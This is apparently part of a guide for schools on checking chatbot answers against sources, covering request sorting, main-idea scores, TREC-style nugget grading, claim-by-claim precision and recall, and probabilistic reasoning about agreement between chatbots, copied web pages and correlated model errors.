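Suppose a sorter is given 1,000 requests, of which 480 are single-answer and 520 are not, and it sorts 77% of each kind correctly. These numbers are close to those in Sierra Leone.

| | Sorter says single-answer | Sorter says other |
|---|---|---|
| 480 single-answer requests | 370 | 110 |
| 520 other requests | 120 | 400 |

The sorter labels 490 requests as single-answer, close to the true count of 480, but 120 of those 490 (about 24%) are mislabeled.

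When single-answer requests are rarer, a larger share of the sorter's single-answer labels are wrong. If only 150 of the 1,000 requests were single-answer, the same sorter would label about 116 of them correctly and mislabel 196 others as single-answer, so 63% of its single-answer labels would be wrong. A school whose teachers mostly ask for lesson plans and worksheets therefore needs a better sorter than one whose teachers mostly ask for facts.

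For a school, the more harmful mistake is to label a factual question open-ended. In the table, the answers to 110 of the 480 factual questions would not be compared with sources. If the chatbot got one in ten of those 110 wrong, 11 false answers could reach a class unchecked. Labeling a story request single-answer mostly wastes time, since a teacher who sees a low score can read the story and dismiss the warning.

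The priorities change when a school compares chatbots by their average scores, because nobody reads the individual answers. Stories with meaningless low scores then distort the result, as the 0.12 on AlignBench shows. Ranking factual answers did little damage there, but the ranking model was given a reference answer. A school that judged factual answers on style alone would probably get much worse results. In either case, a request that is hard to classify should go under "mixed", so that someone checks the facts and judges the rest separately.

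A person should sort requests when the label determines whether anyone checks a particular answer, and when the requests are local, contested or written in shorthand. People should also sort small samples, since 200 requests at 20 seconds each take a little over an hour. Two teachers can sort them independently and then discuss the ones they labelled differently.

A model can do a first sort of thousands of requests if people label a sample to measure its mistakes in each direction. Clearer instructions may reduce those mistakes. Riahi and colleagues compared their LLM judge's ratings with their own and then rewrote its scoring instructions, which raised its exact agreement with them from 76.7% to 82.8%. But they measured the improvement on the same 58 exchanges that had guided the rewriting, so part of it may not carry over to new ones. A school that revises its sorting instructions should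 test them on requests it didn't use for the revision.

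## Comparing an answer with its sources

After sorting the requests, a tester can compare two kinds of content with sources: answers to single-answer requests, and the factual parts of answers to mixed requests. Suppose a chatbot's answer to "The history of basketball", a mixed request, makes these ten claims:

1. James Naismith invented basketball.
2. Naismith was born in Canada.
3. He taught physical education.
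4. He invented the game in Springfield, Massachusetts.
5. He invented it in December 1891.
6. The first game used a soccer ball.
7. The players threw the ball into peach baskets.
8. Each side had nine players.
9. Naismith wrote 13 rules for the game.
10. Men's basketball became an Olympic medal sport in 1936.

All ten statements are true, and the tester has found them all in one encyclopedia article. If the answer gave the date as 1901 instead of 1891, it would read just as well, but a class that used it would learn a date ten years too late.

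The tester can give the answer one score for its main ideas, look for the article's facts in the answer, or look up the answer's claims in the article. A wrong date in the answer hardly changes the main-idea score, but either of the other methods shows it clearly.

### One score for the main ideas

Björkegren and colleagues used a containment score of this kind, from 1 to 10. For the basketball answer, a judge might list five main ideas: Naismith's invention, its time and place, the improvised equipment, the early rules and the Olympics. The article contains all five, so the answer scores 10.

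With the date changed, four of the five ideas still match completely. The fifth still matches the article in saying that the game began in Springfield, so the judge may well accept it too. The score probably stays at 10 or drops to 9, and even a strict judge that rejected the fifth idea entirely would give about 8. The judge in Sierra Leone differed from a human rater by about two points on average, so a tester couldn't tell such a drop from ordinary error.

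The score would also stay at 10 if the chatbot had stopped after its third claim, because the article would still contain everything in the answer.

The closest experiment to the altered date is in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025). They took 100 pairs of similar answers to factual questions and planted one to three errors, such as wrong dates, names or numbers, in one answer of each pair. A judge then had to pick the better answer, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o with a simple instruction was right for 63% of pairs. When a program split both answers into separate facts, checked each one by web search and gave GPT-4o the results, it was right for 81%.

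The wording of the instructions mattered almost as much. With a longer prompt that asked it to write its own answer before judging, GPT-4o reached 78% without search and only 80% with it. Human annotators were right 77% of the time when they chose a winner, but they called 18% of the pairs a tie. These results don't directly test a main-idea score, because GPT-4o chose between two answers and had a source page only if the program searched for one. They do suggest that a judge can overlook a wrong date when nothing makes it check the date separately.

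### Nuggets: looking for the sources' facts in the answer

The tester can also start from the sources and list the nuggets before reading the answer. From the encyclopedia article, a teacher might draw up this list:

| Nugget | Importance | Original answer | Answer with 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Naismith invented basketball | Vital | Yes | Yes |
| He invented it in December 1891 | Vital | Yes | No |
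| The game began in Springfield, Massachusetts | Vital | Yes | Yes |
| Players threw a ball into peach baskets | Vital | Yes | Yes |
| Naismith wrote 13 rules | Okay | Yes | Yes |
| Men's basketball became an Olympic medal sport in 1936 | Okay | Yes | Yes |
| The league that became the NBA dates from 1946 | Okay | No | No |

The original answer contains all four vital nuggets, and the altered one contains three. The score over all seven nuggets falls from 6/7 to 5/7. The tester can also see which fact failed.

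The labels "vital" and "okay" come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates search systems. A vital nugget must appear in any good answer, while an okay nugget is worth having but not essential. TREC first graded answers this way in 2003, when human assessors did all the work. In 2024 it held a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer from what it finds. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how they used GPT-4o to automate the grading:

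1. A language model picks out the passages that are relevant to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads these passages and keeps updating a list of up to 30 facts, each no more than 12 words long.
3. GPT-4o labels each fact vital or okay, and the software keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o reads each system's answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade. GPT-4o labelled it vital that they captured and sold slaves to Europeans, and okay that the trade led to more slavery within Africa. The main score counts only vital nuggets with full support:

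vital score = fully supported vital nuggets / all vital nuggets

A partly supported nugget gets no credit, so it is safer to put only one fact in each. If the teacher had written "James Naismith invented basketball in December 1891" as one nugget, the altered answer would have lost credit for the inventor's name as well as the date.

To test the automatic grading, NIST's assessors graded answers from 45 system entries on 56 of the 301 questions. For 36 questions they edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20 they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about two and a half hours per question. Pradeep and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare how people and the model ranked the systems. Tau is the share of system pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

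Fully automatic grading ranked whole systems much as the assessors did. Tau for the vital score was 0.89 with the edited nuggets and 0.73 with the handwritten ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.89 means the rankings agree on about 94% of pairs. Agreement on single questions was much weaker. With the edited nuggets, tau averaged 0.49, meaning agreement on about three pairs in four. The researchers conclude that the automatic method is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. When people edited the nuggets and the model only looked for them in the answers, the average rose to 0.66.

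GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors. On the 36 questions with edited nuggets, it rated 27% of nuggets as fully supported, while the assessors rated 36% that way, mainly because GPT-4o rated many more as partly supported.

The 2025 track used longer requests, such as one about athletes' pay, inclusion, the business of sport, and changing equipment and training. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found a similar pattern. Vital scores agreed most with the assessors' scores when people had edited the nuggets and a model only did the matching, and least when models did everything.

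This time, the model graded more leniently than the assessors. On 22 requests, the assessors gave the best system a vital score of 0.39, while GPT-4.1, using the same nuggets, gave it 0.48. GPT-4.1's scores were higher for all 20 systems that people had graded, by about 0.09 on average. A school can therefore compare two chatbots' scores if the same judge graded both on the same questions, but it shouldn't compare scores from different judges.

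Scoring an answer against a nugget list doesn't reveal false additions. Suppose the chatbot adds that women first played basketball in 1976. Women had been playing since the 1890s, and 1976 was the year women's basketball entered the Olympics. The answer still contains the same nuggets, so its score doesn't change.

### Giving important facts more weight

"Vital" and "okay" offer only two levels of importance. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use a finer scale. A language model rates each fact from the sources from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The researchers subtract 1 from each rating and divide by 4, which gives a number from 0 to 1. When relevance and salience count equally, a fact's importance is simply the sum of its two numbers. The score is then:

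weighted recall = importance of the facts the answer covers / importance of all the facts

Suppose each vital basketball nugget gets a 5 on both ratings, for an importance of 2, and each okay nugget gets a 3 on both, for an importance of 1. The total is 11. The original answer misses only the NBA, so it scores 10/11, or 0.91. If it also had the wrong date, it would score 8/11, or 0.73. If it had the right date but also left out the 13 rules, it would score 9/11, or 0.82. A teacher could also set the weights by hand, based on what the syllabus requires.

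Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that they covered a few very important facts more reliably than the full set of facts. Their figures only partly support their other conclusion, that models do better on precision than on recall. It holds for biographies, where GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 13% and an unweighted recall of 9%. But on LongFact, a collection of questions about 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

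### Claims: looking up the answer's facts in the sources

In claim-by-claim checking, a person or a program splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "He invented it in December 1901" becomes "James Naismith invented basketball in December 1901". The tester then looks for evidence on each claim and decides whether the evidence supports it.

If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, the usual scores are:

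precision: P = S/T

recall at K: R = min(1, S/K)

F1 at K = 2PR/(P + R)

K is the number of supported claims the tester expects from a full answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The altered basketball answer has nine supported claims out of ten, so its precision is 0.9. If K is 10, its recall and F1 are also 0.9. If K is 20, the same answer has a recall of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.6.

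Recall at K counts supported claims regardless of what they are about. If the chatbot left out the date of the invention and gave Naismith's birthday instead, recall at K would not change, but the answer would be missing a vital nugget.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) credits three programs in particular with shaping this method. FActScore, from 2023, splits a biography into atomic facts, statements with one piece of information each, but its way of splitting text suits only biographies. SAFE, from 2024, also works on other topics. It added steps that replace vague references such as "he" and discard claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore, also from 2024, omits the relevance step, which its developers argued threw out too many claims worth checking. It extracts only claims that evidence could verify, and uses the surrounding sentences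 to work out what each claim refers to.

TREC checks whole sentences instead of separate claims. In its 2024 and 2025 tracks, systems had to cite a passage for each sentence, and a judge decided how well the passage supported it. Full support earned 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. This saves work, but the same score can result from a false detail or from one the source doesn't mention. For example, the encyclopedia article supports everything in "James Naismith invented basketball in Springfield in December 1901" except the date, so the sentence would earn half a point. A true sentence with one detail that the article doesn't mention would also earn half a point.

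Even people found these sentence labels hard to apply consistently. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's assessors on 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. The labels matched 56% of the time. Chance would produce about 34%, given how often each side used each label, so kappa is about 0.33. The assessors found no support in 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. On a different set of questions, where assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, the labels matched 72% of the time. Some of that increase may come from assessors accepting GPT-4o's suggestion.

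GPT-4o may not have made most of the mistakes. Another person regraded a random sample of 537 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o more than with the assessors. In one comparison, the kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the assessors. As with nuggets, the ranking of whole systems was more dependable, with a tau above 0.79 between GPT-4o's ranking and the assessors'.

The next table grades five versions of the basketball answer. The main-idea scores are what a reasonable judge might give.

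| Version of the answer | Main-idea score | Vital nuggets | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 |
| 1891 changed to 1901 | 9 or 10 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 10 |
| Date left out | 10 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 9 |
| False claim about women added | 9 or 10 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
| Only the first claim kept | 10 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 |

A tester needs both nuggets and claims to tell a wrong date from a missing one. The last row also shows that scoring on precision alone favours short answers. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, the model with the highest precision on biographies typically wrote a single sentence, with 0.4 supported claims on average.

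Answers with no claims need their own scoring rule. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that a common measure counts an empty answer as factual because it contains nothing false. They propose also reporting how many answers contain any claims, and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question. Amatya and colleagues instead gave answers without claims a precision of zero. Leaving those answers out would have raised one model's precision on a set of general factual requests from 0.10 to 0.78. A school should therefore say how it scored replies such as "I don't know".

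### How scoring choices change the result

Amatya and colleagues set out to test whether five published methods for training more factual models worked. They applied all five to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used VeriScore to grade biographies and answers to general factual requests. None of the methods brought a substantial improvement, and several choices about grading changed the scores more than the training did.

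One choice was whether to count irrelevant claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and the soil. VeriScore correctly counted these claims as supported, although they were not about Suarez. When the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell for every model that wrote long answers, by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests.

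The published averages suggest that irrelevant claims were given no credit but still counted in the total. The basketball answer, with its wrong date, has a precision of 9/10. If the chatbot adds two true but irrelevant claims, that William Morgan invented volleyball and that he did so in 1895, precision rises to 11/12, which partly hides the error. Giving those two claims no credit but counting them in the total lowers precision to 9/12. Leaving them out of the calculation gives 9/10 again, which is the right figure for a school that wants to know how accurate the relevant claims are.

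The filter made mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Among the claims where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The true drop in precision is therefore probably smaller than reported.

The choice of evidence had a larger effect. The researchers checked the biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. For the original model, which had no extra training, the web supported 12.0 claims per biography and Wikipedia only 5.5, and precision fell from 0.35 to 0.14. Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web, so the main difference was how much each source covered. Two of the trained models also moved from below the original model in the ranking to above it. A school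 that checks answers only against its own textbook should expect something similar, because true claims that aren't in the textbook will get no credit. The next section covers whether the web pages were right.

Splitting an answer into claims isn't fully repeatable either. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. In one biography it extracted bare song titles as claims. In another it counted "was a community leader" twice because one copy had a grammatical error. Each such extra claim changes T and usually S.

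K can also change the result. For the same biographies by the same model, F1 was 0.44 with a K of 5 and 0.33 with a K of 29. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding or removing a chatbot can change every other chatbot's score. Jafari and colleagues object to this practice because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question, not on how much other models wrote. A school that uses recall at K should fix K in advance for each type of question.

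### "Contradicted" and "no support found"

A claim can fail because the evidence contradicts it, or because the tester found no evidence either way. The encyclopedia article gives 1891, not the answer's 1901, so the answer needs correcting unless the article is wrong. If the date had been right but the answer had named the janitor who supplied the peach baskets, and the article didn't mention him, the tester would need to look further but would have no reason to think the name was false.

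Many scoring programs treat contradicted and unconfirmed claims alike. Amatya and colleagues note that a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. An answer with one contradicted claim in ten and an answer with one unconfirmed claim in ten both have a precision of 9/10, although a teacher could reasonably use the second answer after one more search.

Jafari and colleagues counted unconfirmed and contradicted claims separately, and unconfirmed claims were the largest group for every model and every set of questions. Contradicted claims were most common in biographies, where a model might give the wrong year of birth.

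VeriScore can also be wrong when it labels a claim "unsupported". In the hand check of 300 claims, again counting only the claims on which they agreed, the two researchers confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. They thought the evidence supported the other third or so of the rejected claims. A school short of time should have people review the rejected claims first.

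The instructions for that hand check would also work in a school, with slightly clearer names for the labels:

- **Supported:** the evidence states or clearly implies every part of the claim, including names, dates, numbers and places.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence conflicts with any part of the claim.
- **Cannot tell:** the evidence is about something else, is too vague, covers only part of the claim or disagrees with itself.

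The researchers judged claims using only the evidence in front of them, not their own knowledge. They treated evidence about a different person with the same name as neither supporting nor contradicting a claim.

Nugget grading needs the same distinction. TREC labels the date as not supported whether the answer leaves it out or gets it wrong. A school can add a "contradicted" label to separate the two, since a teacher can easily supply a missing date but may not notice a wrong one. For claims, reporting "9 supported, 1 contradicted, 0 cannot tell" is more informative than "90% precision".

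### Choosing a method for a school

A main-idea score suits a school that wants a rough picture of thousands of answers. It can show whether staff mostly use a chatbot to retrieve existing information, which was the question in Sierra Leone. The school can also use it to find answers to factual questions that share little with any source, so that someone can read those first. It shouldn't use the score to decide whether an answer is safe to use in class, because an answer with a wrong date can get nearly full marks.

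Nuggets are best for choosing between chatbots on a fixed set of curriculum questions. Teachers write the list of nuggets for each question once and can reuse it for every chatbot and new version. School questions should need far less time than TREC's. "What is a noun?" might need one vital nugget and two okay ones. If a list takes ten minutes on average, 50 questions take a little over eight hours. A language model can then look for the nuggets in the answers, which is the division of labour that worked best at TREC. The school should also check a sample of the answers claim by claim, because looking for nuggets won't reveal extra claims that a chatbot has made up.

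Claim-by-claim checking makes the most sense for a text that many pupils will read, such as a handout or a revision guide. It takes the longest, because every claim may need its own search, but it is the only one of these methods that covers everything the chatbot added. For a lesson plan, the tester should count only the factual claims.

A teacher with five minutes to check one answer can combine the methods on a small scale. The teacher first writes down the two or three facts the answer must contain, then reads it to check that they are there. Next, the teacher looks up the names, dates and numbers, because they take seconds to search for and errors in them are easy to miss.

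## When a match is evidence that the answer is right

Suppose a school sends 1,000 single-answer requests to a chatbot and looks up each one in a source. The chatbot is right 80% of the time and so is the source, and neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. Each request has one right answer and ten wrong ones, and all the wrong ones are equally likely. On average, the comparison would turn out like this:

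| | Requests | Do the answers match? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | Yes |
| Only the chatbot right | 160 | No |
| Only the source right | 160 | No |
| Both wrong in the same way | 4 | Yes |
| Both wrong in different ways | 36 | No |

The chatbot is right in 640 of the 644 matches, or 99.4%, and in 160 of the 356 mismatches, or 45%. Before the comparison, the tester could only have said that any given answer had an 80% chance of being right.

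A match is strong evidence here because the chatbot and the source rarely give the same wrong answer. Both are wrong on 40 requests, but they agree on only four of them. A mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong, and because they are equally reliable, the source is as likely to be wrong as the chatbot.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let *a* be the probability that the chatbot is right and *b* the probability that the source is. If there are K equally likely right answers and m equally likely wrong ones, then:

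P(match) = ab/K + (1 − a)(1 − b)/m

The first term covers the cases where both are right and happen to give the same right answer. The second covers the cases where both are wrong in the same way. The probability that the chatbot is right is then:

after a match: (ab/K) / P(match)

after a mismatch: (a − ab/K) / (1 − P(match))

The next table keeps *a* and *b* at 0.8 and changes the kind of request.

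| Kind of request | K | m | How often the answers match | Chatbot right after a match | Chatbot right after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date or a definition | 1 | 10 | 64% | 99.4% | 45% |
| A yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 | 68% | 94% | 50% |
| A question with two right answers | 2 | 10 | 32% | 98.8% | 71% |
| A question with ten right answers | 10 | 10 | 7% | 94% | 79% |
| A story | 500 | 500 | 0.1% | 94% | 80% |

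A match on a yes-or-no question is weaker evidence because two wrong answers always match. "When did Naismith invent basketball?" is therefore a better question to check than "Did Naismith invent basketball in 1891?"

Extra right answers mainly make a mismatch weaker evidence that the chatbot is wrong. With ten of them, a mismatch lowers the chance that the chatbot is right by only one percentage point. The comparison can't be used to judge the story, because the tester would see about one match in 735 requests, and each mismatch would leave the chance at 80%, where it started.

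### Applying the model to main ideas

The model assumes that the request has a single answer, that the source also answers the request, and that the tester can tell whether the two answers are the same. Containment scores often violate all three assumptions.

A page that contains four of an answer's five main ideas is evidence for those four and not for the fifth, so the model applies only to individual claims. Even if each of an answer's ten claims has a 99.4% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 94%, assuming that errors in different claims are unrelated.

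For a mixed request, such as one for the history of basketball, many different answers would be good overall (K is large), but only one date for the sport's invention is right (K = 1). A mismatch on that date is therefore much stronger evidence of an error than a low score for the whole answer.

Some pages don't address the question. Suppose this is true of half the pages a search finds, whether or not the chatbot is right. Finding such a page leaves the chance that the chatbot is right at 80%. If the tester counts these pages as mismatches, the chatbot will be right after 71% of "mismatches" instead of 45%. This error matters most for local questions, since a search may find few pages about the place, as in Sierra Leone.

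The judge's mistakes also make a match weaker evidence. If the judge mislabels 5% of matches and 5% of mismatches, the share of wrong answers among apparent matches rises from 0.6% to 2.2%.

A school won't know *a* and *b* exactly, but it can estimate *a* by checking a sample of answers thoroughly. The pattern doesn't depend much on the estimate. If both are 0.9, the chatbot's answer is 99.9% likely to be right after a match and 48% likely after a mismatch. The pattern depends far more on whether the chatbot and the source are independent.

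### Sources with a common origin

Suppose that for half of the 1,000 requests, the chatbot and the source got their answer from the same place. The chatbot's developers may have trained it on the page that the tester opens, or the page's author and the chatbot may both have relied on one encyclopedia article. For those 500 requests the answers always match, 400 times on the right answer and 100 times on a wrong one. The other 500 requests produce 320 right matches and two wrong ones, at the same rates as before. The chatbot is then right in 720 of 822 matches, or 88%. If the two always got their answers from the same place, every answer would match and the chatbot would still be right only 80% of the time. A match would then be no evidence that the answer is right.

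If the chatbot's answer and the search result have a common origin in just one request in ten, the share of matching answers that are wrong rises from 0.6% to 3.5%.

But a common origin doesn't make a mismatch weaker evidence. Answers with the same origin always agree, so every mismatch comes from the independent cases. There are fewer mismatches, 178 instead of 356, but the chatbot is still right in 45% of them. A tester who can't find out whether a source is independent should therefore be cautious about matches but take mismatches as seriously as before.

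Database researchers ran into this problem when they tried to merge conflicting facts from many websites. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) starts from the same formula for facts with one right answer, then adds a probability that one site copied a fact from another. In its opening example, five sites list the employers of five database researchers. Two of the sites copied from a third, so its mistakes appear three times, and a majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

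Their method counts a site that copies from another as less than a full vote. If nine sites each copy 80% of their facts from a tenth site, each of the nine counts as 0.2 of a vote, and the ten sites together count as 2.8 votes.

The method detects copying through shared errors. Suppose that each site is wrong 20% of the time, that a copier takes 80% of its facts from the other site, and that there are ten possible wrong answers. Two sites are then about 40 times as likely to make the same mistake on a given question if one copies from the other, but only 1.2 times as likely to share the right answer. A tester who initially put the chance of copying at 20% should raise it to about 91% after finding one shared error, unless it is an error that many people make independently.

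Dong and colleagues tried the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who had written a book. For 100 of the books, they compared the results with the names on the cover. Choosing the most common list of authors was right for 71 of them. Giving more weight to accurate bookstores raised this to 79, while discounting copies instead raised it to 83. The best version did both, allowed for similar spellings, and got 89 right. Being copied often didn't mean a bookstore was accurate. A vote among the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most was right only 58% of the time.

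A teacher checking one answer can't compare thousands of facts, but can often spot copies by their identical sentences, the same spelling mistake or the same odd figure.

False news stories spread in the same way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy. Some publishers also multiply pages on purpose. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's arguments a third of the time. A tester who counted pages would find plenty of support for those arguments, even though the pages all come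 from the same network.

### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied the same problem using witnesses. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann (2003) imagine a murder case in which one witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports is little evidence that the story is true if the witnesses had a chance to invent it together, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest.

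Bovens and Hartmann therefore call sources independent only if each observes the fact it reports, without influence from the other reports or from the facts behind them. Few web pages meet this standard. Two writers who looked up a date in the same encyclopedia don't meet it, even if neither has seen the other's page.

Independent sources also have to be at least somewhat reliable. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because a false witness could have told any of a huge number of other stories. Having that many possible stories corresponds to a large m in the model. He added that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed, claiming that independent agreement was enough.

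The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives a proof that supports Lewis. If two reports are independent and neither makes a claim more probable on its own, the two together leave its probability unchanged. Michael Huemer, who had published an early argument for the same conclusion, later questioned how the proof defines independence and a worthless report, but the result holds under the usual definitions.

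If a chatbot has an 80% chance of being right, a matching answer from a source that picks at random among one right answer and ten wrong ones leaves that chance at exactly 80%. Such a source is right one time in eleven, and it is just as likely to give any particular wrong answer. Dong and colleagues require a good source to do better than this, by being more likely to give the true value than any particular false one.

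What the witnesses agree on also matters. In *Bayesian Epistemology*, Olsson (2018) compares two pairs of witnesses to a robbery. One pair describes a red-headed man in his forties with a blue leather jacket and green shoes, and the other mentions only a man in a blue leather jacket. Both pairs agree completely, but the more detailed agreement is more striking. One measure Olsson discusses divides the probability that all the reports are true by the probability that they would all be true if they were unrelated. For two identical reports, this gives 10 if the content had a one in ten chance of being true and 1,000 if it had a one in a thousand chance.

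Agreement on "December 1891" is better evidence than agreement on "the nineteenth century", because a careless writer could have given many other dates. *Testimony* (2003) examines a related effect, in which an unlikely report from several independent witnesses justifies more confidence than a likelier one would have. The peach baskets in the history of basketball are one such unlikely detail. But copying would explain the same odd detail on two websites just as well as its being true, so the match only helps if the sites are independent.

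Perfect agreement can even suggest bias. *Too good to be true* (2016) models witnesses who all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide less evidence than three. If one in 100 is biased and the odds of guilt start out even, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree.

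Eyewitnesses often make mistakes, so complete agreement among many of them suggests that something was wrong with the line-up. Pages about easy facts should agree, so it isn't suspicious when ten dictionaries define a noun the same way. But if ten pages give exactly the same figure for something hard to count, such as the number of people who speak a small language, they probably all took it from one estimate.

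### A shared error: the Dead Sea

The Sierra Leone chatbot wrongly claimed that the Dead Sea is the saltiest body of water on Earth, and many websites could contain the same error. The Dead Sea is about 34% salt by weight, while Lake Assal in Djibouti is about 35% and Gaet'ale Pond in Ethiopia is about 43%.

Some travel writers who repeat this claim may have copied it, but the Dead Sea is so famous for its salt that people can also make this mistake independently. Wrong answers to this question aren't spread across many alternatives, so the calculation that gave 99.4% doesn't apply.

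Suppose a school has a set of questions like this one, with well-known wrong answers. The chatbot and the websites are each right 30% of the time, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, they would agree on the right answer 90 times and on a wrong answer 441 times, so a match would lower the chance that the chatbot is right from 30% to 17%.

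A popular wrong answer is much less harmful when the chatbot and the search results are both usually right. If *a* and *b* are 0.8 and errors are independent, a matching answer has at least a 94% chance of being right, even if every wrong answer is the same. The problem is questions that most people and most chatbots get wrong, and a tester can't always recognise them in advance.

When two language models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the larger one, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared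 more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Asking a second chatbot is therefore a weak way to check the first. Olsson cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the majority of a large group is almost certainly right if its members are independent and each somewhat reliable. In the Colombian test, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

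In a much smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two companies all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models grading other models' answers were about as correlated when they came from different companies as when they came from the same one.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic about agreement among models. Its simulations show that a vote becomes more accurate as the models' errors become less correlated. But the simulations also include a particular wrong answer that models tend to give when they err, and when every model gives it, no measure of agreement can reveal the error.

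Websites are not language models, so these rates don't show how often a chatbot and a web page make the same mistake. But a page written with a chatbot may well share the chatbot's errors. A teacher can partly avoid the problem by searching for the question instead of the answer. A search for "lakes by salinity" is more likely to find measurements than a search for "Dead Sea saltiest".

### How reliable the sources are

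A source's quality matters most when its answer doesn't match the chatbot's. The next table is based on the assumptions that the chatbot is right 80% of the time, that there is one right answer and ten wrong ones, and that the source is independent of the chatbot.

| Source is right | Chatbot right after a match | Chatbot right after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 97.6% | 68% |
| 80% | 99.4% | 45% |
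| 95% | 99.9% | 17% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 4% |

The chatbot is probably still right if a poor website contradicts it, but almost certainly wrong if the contradiction comes from a source that is almost never wrong.

In the second half of 2025, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, with web search always on (*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, 2025). They took credibility ratings for the sites the chatbots found mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. Between 71% (GPT-5) and 86% (Perplexity) of the rated sources were credible, and 0.7% to 2.3% were clearly unreliable. Most of the others had mixed records.

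A small share of bad sources can still reach many users. About one conversation in seven with the two GPT models included at least one disinformation site. Qwen Chat rarely cited unreliable sources, but when it did, about 60% of the facts in the answer relied on them.

Vykopal and colleagues also had a language model check each claim in the answers against the pages the assistant had cited. The cited pages supported 74% to 86% of the claims, and the credible ones among them supported 72% to 81%. Credible pages supported 81% to 87% of claims about health but only 53% to 67% of claims about local issues. A school outside the countries that dominate the web should expect the lower range for questions about its own region.

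These percentages aren't values of *b*. A credible site can contain a wrong page, and the researchers chose topics that attract misinformation, so ordinary school facts are probably safer. But fact-checkers had already published articles on every claim, which they haven't done for most school questions, and 16% to 35% of the assistants' citations led to fact-checking sites.

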